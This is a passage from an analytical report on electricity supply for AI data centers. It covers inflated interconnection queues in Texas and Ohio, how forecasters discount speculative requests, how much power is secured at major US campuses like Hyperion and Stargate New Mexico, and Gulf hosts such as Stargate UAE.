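The objection is therefore strongest for a campus that already has firm service. A campus still waiting for it can either idle its chips for a few hundred hours a year or go without power for all 8,760. If the chips had already arrived, a year without power would waste $6 billion of hardware on the same assumptions. Most owners would accept curtailment on those terms, and those who value every hour could pay for batteries or turbines instead.

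The harder problem is getting an owner to keep the promise to cut demand once connected, perhaps in the last week of an important run. PJM's proposed penalty, a 120-day suspension, looks strong enough. Ignoring an instruction to stop for two hours would save about $1.4 million in computing time, while the suspension would cost nearly $2 billion if the campus had no other supply.

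## Speculative and duplicate requests in utility forecasts

Utilities decide which lines and power plants to build partly based on how much power developers request, and many of those requests will never become data centers. By late July 2026, customers had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). That is more than five times the state's record demand. The chief executive of ERCOT, the grid operator, told state senators on July 29 that demand would reach about 175 GW by 2032, according to Cobler's *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (2026). That is 84 GW above the record, and the increase includes growth in demand from homes and factories.

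### How one campus becomes several requests

Developers rarely know which utility can supply a campus soonest, and studies can take up to two years. They therefore apply in several places at once and, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*, go ahead with whichever site turns out best. Land speculators also apply, without a tenant, because AI companies value a site with a place in the queue more than bare land. In Texas, a company could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

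Suppose an AI company wants one 1 GW campus and applies to two utilities in Texas and one in Ohio. A landowner in the second Texas utility's area also applies for 1 GW, hoping to sell the company a site. The company eventually chooses Ohio.

| Utility | Requests received | Added to its forecast | Power actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas utility A | Company, 1 GW | 1 GW | 0 |
| Texas utility B | Company, 1 GW; landowner, 1 GW | 2 GW | 0 |
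| Ohio utility | Company, 1 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | | 4 GW | 1 GW |

Each utility has recorded its requests correctly, but together their forecasts add up to four times the real demand. ERCOT could identify the company's two Texas requests as duplicates if the company disclosed them. It would have more trouble with the landowner's request, which a different applicant filed, and with the one in Ohio.

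Assuming that a quarter of requests are real would give the right national total but the wrong forecast for each utility. It would predict 0.25 GW of demand in Ohio, a quarter of what is needed there, and 0.75 GW in Texas that never arrives.

### How much of the Texas queue is real

ERCOT's large-load queue held 38.1 GW in September 2022, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's status reports. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* gives 63 GW for the end of 2024 and about 226 GW for November 2025. The total then more than doubled by July 2026. Some of that growth came in March, when ERCOT added 137 newly received submissions at once, totaling about 140 GW.

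Only 5.9 GW of large loads were in use in April 2026. The 2022 queue is a better comparison for that figure than the current queue, which includes requests that are a few months old. Even if every large load in use had come from the 2022 queue, only about 15% of that queue would have been running three and a half years later. Adding the 3.2 GW that ERCOT had approved but that was not yet operating raises the share to 24%. These figures are a rough guide to today's requests, because the early applicants probably included more cryptocurrency mines and fewer AI campuses.

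The supply of generation also limits how much new load can run. Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media. The consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection will have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). If that applied to the whole 474 GW, less than 95 GW could run by then. This estimate doesn't separate real projects from speculative ones, since a developer with a tenant and financing can also be left without power.

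The cost is also hard to believe. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for the data centers in the Texas queue would cost almost $13 trillion, roughly two fifths of annual US GDP.

### Comparing forecasts with chip supply

The consultancy London Economics International made a similar check for the whole United States in July 2025. It added up the data center growth that American utilities and grid operators forecast through 2030, then estimated how much power the world's new AI chips could use over the same period. The American forecasts would have required more than 90% of those chips, although the United States accounted for less than half of world demand.

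If American data centers got half the chips, they could account for at most about 55% of the forecast growth. This suggests the summed forecasts were nearly twice as high as they should have been. The raw Texas queue was exaggerated much more, probably because many utilities had already discounted the requests they received before making their forecasts.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which often opposes utilities' plans for new gas plants, commissioned the study. The result also depends on a forecast of chip production, which manufacturers can expand if orders keep growing. But the method has an advantage over counting applications, because each chip can be installed in only one place.

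### How forecasters discount requests

A forecaster can treat each request as a chance of new demand:

expected demand = requested power × chance of completion × share of the requested power used

The chance that a requested project is built usually depends on how far along it is. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) divides requests into contracts and "officer letters". All parties have signed the contracts, and the customer has backed them with money. In an officer letter, an officer of the transmission company attests that an unsigned project is viable. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

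| Status | Requested | Chance of completion | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 10 GW | 80% | 8 GW |
| Officer letter | 30 GW | 40% | 12 GW |
| Application only | 60 GW | 5% | 3 GW |
| Total | 100 GW | | 23 GW |

If the finished sites used 75% of the power they had requested, the forecast would fall to about 17 GW.

The most speculative requests can affect a forecast the most because there are so many of them. In April 2026, Texas had 321 GW of requests with no studies submitted, so changing their assumed completion rate by one percentage point changes the forecast by 3.2 GW. Nobody has good data for estimating that rate, since most of the requests are too new to have succeeded or failed.

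In June 2025, ERCOT defended a forecast that discounted officer-letter and data center loads based on how earlier ones had turned out and pushed dates back by 180 days, according to S&P Global. If demand is rising steadily, that delay removes half a year's growth from the forecast for any given date.

By 2026, the undiscounted figures were implausibly high. ERCOT's preliminary forecast, based on utility reports, put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, though ERCOT said the forecast was "not a prediction of what will be built". In May, ERCOT (2026) asked the Texas commission to let it adjust the numbers, either by applying a historical completion rate or by counting projects that qualified for Batch Zero, its first joint study of large loads.

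The commission chose Batch Zero on June 18. It told ERCOT to use the "base load" in that study, meaning projects that keep the capacity ERCOT allocated to them in earlier studies (ERCOT, 2026). Commissioners said this would ground planning in actual numbers (ERCOT, 2026).

Batch Zero is the better choice for planning transmission, because a completion rate of 20% doesn't identify which substations to expand. Batch Zero is less suited to estimating total demand in the 2030s, because it omits every real project that was not ready in time and can include projects that later fail.

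### PJM's forecast and the effect of delays

PJM forecast 32 GW of growth between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers. If half of the data center growth failed to appear, total growth would fall to 17 GW.

In January 2026, PJM lowered its demand forecast for the next few years, partly because it had examined data center requests more closely, but raised its forecast for the mid-2030s. Utilities have since cut their near-term figures for large loads again. Such revisions are large compared with any one campus, so they are better evidence of the quality of the requests than of what a particular developer will do.

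NERC has found that connection delays make demand harder to forecast. If a utility expects a 1 GW campus in 2028 but the campus doesn't get power until 2030, the forecast is 1 GW too high for two years, even though the project is real. Delays also encourage duplicate requests, because a developer who can't tell which utility will deliver power first has good reason to apply to more than one.

In its latest long-term assessment, NERC forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW in ten years, almost 70% more than the growth it forecast in the previous one, and a FERC official attributed most of this growth to new data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*. NERC compiles its assessment largely from what utilities and grid operators report, so duplicate requests that they fail to remove can carry over into the national total.

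### What happened when utilities asked for commitments

Utilities and regulators now try to make unserious requests expensive or ineligible. AEP Texas, for example, asks customers for a study fee, construction money up front, and proof that they can pay and that they control the site. The utility also requires customers to disclose overlapping requests and where they intend to get their electricity, Data Center Frontier reports.

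A flat fee alone does little to deter speculative or duplicate requests. In the example above, the AI company would pay $200,000 for its two requests in Texas, where the minimum study fee is $100,000, while the hardware on its campus would cost perhaps $30 billion. BIC Magazine expected the fee and the disclosure rule to shrink the queue as speculators withdrew. ERCOT said a few cancellations in February and early March 2026 reduced the total slightly, but the queue soon grew again.

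Minimum payments are a much stronger deterrent. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved AEP Ohio's tariff for new data centers larger than 25 MW. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. A company that signed three 1 GW contracts and built only one campus would owe minimum payments on 2.55 GW. AEP Ohio's data center requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW.

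That drop of more than half is the clearest evidence that many requests were speculative. Some of the departing projects may have been real campuses that developers took to a utility with easier terms. The remaining 13 GW isn't certain to be built.

Batch Zero filters requests by how ready they are. Applicants had to submit technical studies and other data by July 10, 2026. A preliminary count in September included 362 loads totaling 191.8 GW and excluded 373 projects totaling more than 300 GW (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Oncor, the largest utility in Texas, had nearly 300 GW of requests, and Utility Dive reported that about 44 GW of them qualified.

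| Area | Before the filter | After | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Over 30 GW | About 13 GW | About 43% |
| ERCOT (preliminary) | Over 490 GW | 191.8 GW | About 39% |
| Oncor, within ERCOT | Nearly 300 GW | About 44 GW | About 15% |

These shares don't measure how many projects will be completed, because qualifying for Batch Zero does not guarantee a project any power and excluded projects can apply for a later batch. The loads in Batch Zero still add up to twice the state's record demand. ERCOT aimed to start the next batch around June 2027 and to finish the Batch Zero transmission plan that fall, so an excluded campus that needs new lines has little chance of full grid power by 2030.

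Even signed contracts probably overstate near-term demand. AEP Texas had contracts for 41 GW through 2030, 88% of it for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. This one utility would be supplying almost half of the state's record demand, and its parent company warns that the timing depends on available resources.

The governor's audit of data centers could expose more duplicates because it covers ownership as well as power and water. ERCOT sent the survey to 461 projects, and 95% of those in the audit had responded by December 3, 2026, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). A reply shows that someone still backs the project, but it is a much smaller commitment than a minimum payment. ERCOT planned to present its findings on December 17. Outside researchers will have little to check, because only six projects had said they were open to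 publishing their answers.

### Could the forecasts be too low?

Some utilities have had to raise their forecasts repeatedly. Arizona Public Service now expects sales to grow 8–10% a year through 2030, at least three percentage points more than in its previous forecast, which it had raised a year earlier. T&D World's *Oncor Executives Prep for 20% Pop in Spending Plans* reports that its sales to businesses rose 14.5% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year before. *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026) reports that CenterPoint, the Houston-area utility, expects 50% growth by the end of 2029.

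The Arizona sales figures are good evidence of growth, since customers used and paid for that electricity. They don't show how much of the growth came from AI, because the utility also serves a huge Taiwan Semiconductor campus. The forecasts deserve more caution because utilities earn a regulated profit on what they build, and their executives gave these forecasts to investors.

Discounting can also remove real demand. A forecast that counts only today's qualified projects misses any campus whose developer has not applied yet. It may also miss a campus that starts on its own gas turbines and whose developer requests grid power later. Colossus 2 ran on its own turbines for 13 months before TVA connected it. Where power is scarce, slow sales growth can reflect customers waiting for power rather than weak demand.

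A forecast can therefore be too low for one utility while the national total is too high. In the four-request example, a 75% discount left the Ohio utility planning for far too little demand. The evidence still suggests that forecasts of total demand are too high, because the comparison with chip supply doesn't depend on where developers build. Political limits could reduce demand further in Texas, where the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centers.

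### What the totals reveal about the largest site

A 474 GW queue could contain hundreds of 1 GW campuses or a few dozen much larger ones, and ERCOT publishes only the combined megawatts of its queue, according to LLI Radar. However, Henry reports in *Large Load Update* that 80 of the requests before ERCOT in October 2025 were for more than 1 GW each. If only 5% of those were built at full size, Texas would get four such campuses, so several sites of more than 1 GW could still be built by 2030 even if the queue is heavily inflated.

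Discounting requests by their chance of completion works for a regional forecast but makes little sense for a single site. A 5 GW request with a 20% chance of completion adds 1 GW to the regional forecast, but the site itself might reach 5 GW, stop at a smaller size or never open.

Duplicates matter here too. Suppose ten requests for 5 GW come from ten unrelated projects, each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

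1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If all ten requests come from one company that wants a single campus, and that project has a 5% chance of being built, the chance that any of the requests leads to a campus is also 5%. The queue total is 50 GW whether the requests are duplicates or separate projects.

The most advanced projects in Texas also tend to be smaller. Utility Dive reported in August 2026 that the 17 most advanced large loads would together reach about 6.6 GW after growing for about five years, an average of 390 MW each. The loads in Batch Zero averaged 530 MW, and those excluded from it averaged more than 800 MW. Large campuses may take longer to prepare, but it also costs an applicant almost nothing to request more power.

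Even the total for those 17 loads only loosely limits the size of the largest. ERCOT counts a load as large if it is at least 75 MW, so 16 of them could total as little as 1.2 GW, leaving up to 5.4 GW for one site. Such an uneven split is very unlikely, but ruling it out would require the contract or construction records for each site.

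## Announced American campuses and what has been built or secured

Plans for nine of the largest American campuses add up to about 19.6 GW of IT power. Running computers, approved power plants and supply contracts cover about 44% of that, and only 2.7 GW was energized in November 2026. The largest plan is Meta's, for 5 GW of computing capacity at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but by early December regulators had approved only about 30% of the new power generation planned for the campus.

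### The candidates for 2030

All figures in the table are in gigawatts. The supply column gives facility power, and the other columns give IT power.

| Campus | Announced (IT) | Supply approved or contracted (facility) | Being built (IT) | Energized (IT) | Expected date | Secured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5.00 | 2.2 | 1.63 | 0 | 2028, with more power plants in 2030–31 | 30% |
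| Project Camellia, Georgia | 2.29 | 3.2 | None confirmed | 0 | 2028–2032 | 100% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 | Unclear | 1.89 | 0.37 | 2028 | 16% or more |
| Microsoft in Reeves County, Texas | 2.23 | 2.67 | None confirmed | 0 | From 2028 | 100% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1.93 | Unclear | 0.89 | 1.04 | 2028 | 54% or more |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1.75 | None | 1.75 | 0 | 2028, if permitted | 0% |
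| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.53 | At least 1.3 | 0.29 | 1.25 | 2027 | 81% or more |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 1.40 | Unclear | 1.40 | 0 | First power in January 2027 | Unclear, counted as 0% |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.20 | None final | None confirmed | 0 | 2028–2032 | 0% |
| Total | 19.6 | | 7.8 | 2.7 | | 44% |

The announced figures for Fairwater, New Carlisle, New Mexico and Colossus 2 are the finished sizes that Epoch AI projects. The figures for OpenAI's campus in Georgia and Microsoft's in Reeves County, Texas, are conversions from contracted supply, using a PUE of 1.4 for Georgia and 1.2 for Texas.

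The "being built" column shows projected capacity minus the capacity already running. It is an upper estimate because Epoch AI lists a site's full planned size once construction starts, even if work on some buildings has not begun.

The last column uses this ratio:

secured share = IT power that is running, or that approved or contracted supply could support ÷ announced IT power

Where supply contracts are unclear, this count includes only running capacity, so the true share built or secured could be higher. At Fairwater, for example, the grid operator was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026. If all of that were firm supply for the campus, its share would rise from 16% to 54%.

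The overall share of 44% depends heavily on the two campuses at 100%, which account for more than half of the secured power. Without them, it is 27%. At one, Georgia Power will deliver 3.2 GW to OpenAI in phases until 2032, under a contract in which OpenAI agrees to cut demand at times. At the other, in Texas, Chevron has a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft from 2.67 GW of off-grid gas generation, according to UA.News' *SpaceX prawdopodobnie z pierwszym zezwoleniem na centrum danych w Teksasie*.

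An off-grid plant also needs spare generators, so the Reeves County campus could turn out smaller than 2.23 GW.

The table leaves out announced campuses of 5 GW or more in Texas, Utah and Pennsylvania. It also leaves out a campus of nearly 10 GW in Ohio that the Trump administration announced in 2026 (CNA, *NextEra, Brookfield plan $100 billion data center at US uranium site*, 2026). If none of the Ohio campus's power is secured, including it would lower the overall share to about 30%. Including other very large plans without a firm power supply would lower it further.

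Shackelford is the least documented of the sites already under construction. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have about 310,000 H100-equivalents on January 1, 2027. Those would need about 0.26 GW with chips like Abilene's, or less with newer ones, so most of the 1.4 GW would come later.

### Hyperion's approved power supply

Meta announced Hyperion in December 2024 as a $10 billion project in Richland Parish. It now expects to invest more than $50 billion in a campus of nearly 10 million square feet, according to Biz New Orleans' *Judge Rejects Meta Challenge in Hyperion Case*. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $50 billion would buy computing hardware for only about 1.7 GW, so the published figure either excludes most of the chips or doesn't cover the full 5 GW.

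The local utility, Entergy Louisiana, is building gas plants for the campus. The state's Public Service Commission approved three of them in August 2025. Entergy wants to add seven more units with a combined 5,278 MW, which would bring the total to about 7,500 MW, according to Biz New Orleans' *Data Center Boom Raises New Pollution Concerns*. The three approved plants therefore account for about 2,200 MW, or 30% of the planned generation.

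If 7.5 GW of generation is enough for 5 GW of computing, the approved plants can support about 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's projection for 2028 is similar, at 1.632 GW. The comparison is rough because Entergy can also draw on its other power plants and uses the same network to serve other customers.

The seven new units would cost $12.9 billion, or about $2.4 billion per gigawatt. That is less than a tenth of the cost of the computing hardware, so Meta could probably afford them. Time is the bigger problem, because Entergy expects the units to enter service in 2030 and 2031. Each would support about 0.5 GW of computing on average. If three of the seven opened in 2030, Hyperion could have power for about 3 GW of computing at the end of that year, compared with about half as much if none did.

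The commission was due to vote on the new units on December 16, 2026, under a fast-track procedure for large industrial projects. Two weeks earlier, groups opposed to the plan asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted the procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

Regulators have little independent evidence that Meta will need 5 GW. Administrative law judge Melanie Verzwyvelt found that Entergy didn't have the data behind Meta's projected demand, although it was using that projection to decide how much generation to build. She ordered Meta to provide supporting evidence. Meta objected that the information was unnecessary and could expose business secrets, and the Louisiana Public Service Commission sided with Meta 3–1 (WWNO, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026).

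That vote suggests the commission will probably approve the plants, but it also means approval would be weak evidence of the campus's eventual size. Entergy says advance payments, minimum monthly bills and financial guarantees from Meta protect its other customers. These commitments are better evidence than the projection, because Meta would lose money if it overstated its needs.

Approval would raise Hyperion's secured share to 100% by this measure, but it would not speed up construction of the plants. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants already under construction has exceeded its original budget and that Entergy had acquired only 41 of 320 right-of-way tracts. The expansion also needs about 240 miles of new high-voltage lines. Three of the seven units would be in another parish, Pointe Coupee, so the campus will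 depend on the transmission network even though Entergy is building generation for it.

The 5 GW might not all be at one campus. WWNO describes Evest as a newer data center, separate from Hyperion, and the ten plants would supply both. If the two are close together, they could still count as a single site.

### New Carlisle's steady expansion

Of these sites, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, has expanded closest to schedule. It passed 1 GW of facility power only about two months later than forecast, although Epoch AI has since moved the date of the latest expansion step from June to October.

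To complete the rest of the plan, Amazon would have to keep building at about the same pace. The campus would have to add about 650 MW a year to get from 1,037 MW in November 2026 to 1,925 MW in March 2028, the date in Epoch AI's June projections. It added 639 MW in the year to November 2026.

Fairwater Wisconsin has a much harder schedule. It would have to add 1,894 MW by the second quarter of 2028, or between 1.1 and 1.4 GW a year. That is at least three times what Microsoft added there in the latest year, and a faster rate than any campus in the table has reached.

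Hyperion's date is even more doubtful if Epoch AI's June projection holds, in which the campus goes from no computing capacity in December 2026 to full size on January 1, 2028. The date in the November ranking is only "2028". If Meta had until the end of that year, it would need to add a little under 800 MW a year, only slightly more than the recent leaders added.

At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the hardware, already has a customer for it, and is repeating work it has already done there. The site probably runs on grid power, so it doesn't have to wait for its own plant. This doesn't prove that the utility has committed to supply the full 1,925 MW, but 54% of that capacity is already running.

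New Carlisle may be less useful for a very large training run than its power suggests. In June, Epoch AI projected that the finished campus would have 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion would have 3.7 million with 15% less power, because its chips are expected to be more efficient. QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, was to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, although its projected power is too low for Epoch AI's top five.

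### Stargate New Mexico's missing power plant

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in Santa Teresa, New Mexico. By October 2026, more than 4,000 people were working there, and the data center buildings were nearly complete but had no electricity. When Oracle showed reporters around, the power plant site was empty except for a truck carrying sample equipment, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

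Oracle first planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators. In June it switched to fuel cells made by Bloom Energy, Lopez (2026) reported in *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*. Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They still release carbon dioxide and some other pollutants, so the plant needs a state air permit.

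The permit has met one delay after another:

- **August:** The state's Supreme Court paused the process after an environmental group claimed that it was unfair.
- **September:** The court rejected the group's petition and let the process resume, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026).
- **October:** State officials disclosed that updated modeling had doubled the expected concentrations of pollutants. Oracle then proposed a new design.
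- **November:** The developers and the state's Environment Department asked to cancel a public hearing due to start on December 7.

Oracle says in *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases* that the new design cuts permitted emissions by about 35% and responds to questions from regulators and the public. But the design also gave the state more to review. The department could not estimate how long the review would take, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). The decision will probably fall to the administration of Deb Haaland, the incoming governor, who plans to pause large data center development on her first day in office.

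The plant needs a gas pipeline as well as a permit. The state rejected a pipeline route across its trust land and then asked federal regulators for a new environmental review. Oracle's developers are trying to arrange backup power from El Paso Electric, but it may be far less than the campus needs.

The campus may also be smaller than Epoch AI projects. Bloom Energy now says the campus will use only 1,600 MW of the plant's 2,462 MW. The other 862 MW may be spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, which an off-grid campus would need. At its usual PUE of 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate of 1,750 MW of IT power implies a total of 2,450 MW, nearly the plant's full capacity. A limit of 1,600 MW would leave 1.1 GW for the computers at that PUE, or 1.3 GW at a PUE of 1.2. In either case, New Mexico would drop out of the top five.

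County commissioners approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter in September 2025, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, that amount would pay for the hardware of a 5.5 GW campus. It could also cover several generations of chips at a smaller campus, so it is poor evidence of the project's size. The approval shows that the county supports the project, but the bonds don't provide any electricity.

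Epoch AI's date of 2028 is still possible. Fuel cells come in small units, so Oracle could start part of the campus while it installs the rest, and the buildings are almost ready. But the developers would need the permit and the pipeline fairly early in 2027, which looks unlikely.

### Why more than half of the power is unsecured

Phased construction explains much of the gap. A developer announces what a site could eventually hold, then arranges power for the next phase. Paying for 5 GW of supply years before the computers arrive would be wasteful, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean the plan is in trouble.

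Forecasts for the whole country show a similar pattern. Developers have announced 300 GW of American data center capacity for 2027–2030, and the consultancy Rystad Energy expects 121 GW, or 40%, to be built, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The expected share is much higher for the earlier years:

| Planned opening | Announced | Expected | Share |
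|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 66% |
| 2029–30 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 26% |

These percentages are Rystad Energy's estimates of how much developers will finish, not how much power they have secured, and they cover data centers of every size. They still suggest that a forecast should count much less than the full capacity announced for the later phases of a very large campus.

Some developers announce campuses before they control the land or have a tenant. A developer can often buy an option, the right to buy or lease a site later, for much less than the land would cost, and then advertise everything the site might hold.

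The Paducah campus is also at an early stage. The Department of Energy has selected Brookfield to lease the land and NextEra to build the power generation, but in July 2026 they still had to negotiate final contracts, according to Paducah American Energy Hub's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026). Neither company trains frontier AI models, so the campus will need a tenant. State regulators also have to approve the campus's power agreement.

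The project's headline figure of 4.6 GW overstates its size, because up to 2.6 GW of that would be batteries, which store electricity but don't produce it. The rest would be up to 2 GW of gas generation. The campus would use up to 1.8 GW of facility power, including a little over 1.2 GW for computing. It is due to open in 2028 and reach full size in 2032. If it grew evenly, it would have about 0.6 GW for computing in 2030, too little to be the largest site. Its strongest asset is probably the transmission capacity left over from the enrichment plant.

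Local opposition can stop a particular campus but has less effect on the national total. Texas resumed permits for data centers in mid-November after a freeze, though its governor-elect has promised another pause. Rystad Energy estimates that a pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. Slow construction has already pushed more than 20 GW, nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28, past its planned year.

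On-site power doesn't protect a developer from such a pause, because gas plants need state permits too. That matters for Reeves County if any of Chevron's permits are still outstanding. The first permit after the Texas freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project at Starbase (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). That budget would buy hardware for less than 1 GW, so the project is unlikely to be the largest site.

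A federal court has refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over the gas turbines already running at Colossus 2, and the federal government wants to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). SpaceXAI's new grid connection makes the campus less vulnerable if the company loses the suit.

New utility rules may gradually narrow the gap between announced and secured capacity. From January 2027, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A 1 GW campus would need up to $1.5 billion in collateral, which should discourage developers without a tenant from reserving that much power.

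### What the 2028 totals may miss

The five largest planned campuses that Epoch AI lists all have completion dates in 2027 or 2028, partly because Epoch lists a site only after construction starts. A campus that breaks ground in 2027 or 2028 could also be running by 2030, since the three current leaders all got their first power within 16 months of breaking ground. The 2028 totals may therefore understate the power available at the largest site in 2030.

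The Georgia and Reeves County campuses would both rank among the five largest planned if their contracted supply supports as much computing as the table assumes, but neither is on Epoch AI's November list. The 2028 figure also omits Hyperion's later phases. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the completed Hyperion campus to have 5 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 3.7 million it later projected for January 2028.

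This objection is most convincing for campuses that already have a supply contract or power plants under review. An unannounced newcomer could put up buildings quickly but would struggle to get several gigawatts of power by 2030. Even Entergy, which has a site and a customer, doesn't expect its next gas units before then.

The 2028 totals can also be too high. Epoch AI's projection for Fairwater Wisconsin has fallen from 3.3 GW of facility power to about 2.7 GW. The New Mexico site accounts for 19% of the 9.1 GW of IT power planned at the five largest sites, and its power plant has neither a permit nor a fuel supply.

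## The Gulf states and other power-rich hosts

A developer who can't get several gigawatts at one American site could look abroad. The largest attempt so far is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the Emirati company G42 and several American partners plan a 5 GW campus. The campus had no confirmed computing capacity by mid-November 2026. Iranian attacks on other data centers in the country had also led officials to consider splitting up most of the project.

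### What makes a host power-rich

Besides cheap energy, a good host country for a very large campus needs a short approval process and either spare generation or the ability to build it within a few years. Its grid must also be big enough to stay stable if a multi-gigawatt customer suddenly disconnects. Countries with small populations and plentiful energy, such as Norway, often have grids that are too small.

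The table compares a 5 GW campus with national peak demand, in round figures. The figures for Norway and France are record winter peaks. The UAE figure is based on average demand of roughly 20 GW in 2025 and an assumed summer peak about 1.5 times as high.

| Country | Peak demand | Share a 5 GW campus would add |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 25 GW | 20% |
| UAE | About 30 GW | 17% |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 70 GW | 7% |
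| France | 102 GW | 5% |

ERCOT's 3.2 GW threshold for a sudden loss of demand is about 3.5% of Texas's record peak demand. The same share of the UAE's peak is only about 1 GW. The comparison is crude because the real limit depends on which power plants are running and on links to neighboring countries. But it suggests that a 5 GW campus on a grid of that size would have to stay connected through almost every disturbance, or have its own generators that shut down when the computers do.

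China is the only country besides the United States where a 5 GW campus would use a very small share of national power. Epoch AI's estimates for a 3.3 GW site, scaled up to 5 GW, imply that the campus would need about 0.4% of China's average power, compared with 8% of France's and 14% of Britain's.

### The plan for Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI will use the chips, which G42 will probably own.

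Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

The other 4 GW is still only planned. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with other companies, including Google and Microsoft, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). If several companies shared the campus, none of them could use all 5 GW for one training run.

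The UAE doesn't have 5 GW of spare power. In The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the adviser Andrea Zanon calculates that the full campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers used in 2025.

State-backed companies are building two large new sources. One is a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, specifically for data centers, with $980 million in financing. The other combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. It costs $6.1 billion, about a fifth as much as the computing hardware for a gigawatt. Supplying the whole campus this way would take five such projects, with 26 GW of panels, and cost about $30 billion. The UAE also has nuclear reactors at Barakah and many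 older gas plants, but these already serve other customers.

Summer heat reduces a gas plant's maximum output. Aigazine's *OpenAI building UAE AI site with 1GW power capacity*, which relays findings from SemiAnalysis, describes four on-site turbines that could produce 1.3 GW in ideal conditions but only about 1 GW in the desert. This is probably the same plant that Zanon describes, so adding the two figures would probably count it twice.

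Cooling demand peaks on the same hot days. If the peak PUE is 1.3 to 1.4, a plant delivering 1 GW can support only 0.7 to 0.8 GW of computing, and less if a turbine breaks down. Epoch AI counts Stargate UAE's gigawatt as IT power, so the finished cluster would need another 0.3 to 0.4 GW from the grid when Emirati households use the most air conditioning. A campus in Norway would avoid much of this problem.

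### How much was running by late 2026

G42's contractors began clearing land in June 2025. The first 200 MW was due in the third quarter of 2026, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, an early promotional account. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described that stage as expected in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first stage was almost finished and quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company as saying that work "never stopped" after the attacks.

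Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site's current capacity as zero on November 18. The table shows its projections and the training compute they would allow in a 100-day run using the whole site, 8-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 | 1.5e27 FLOP |
| January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2.02 million | 1.2e28 FLOP |

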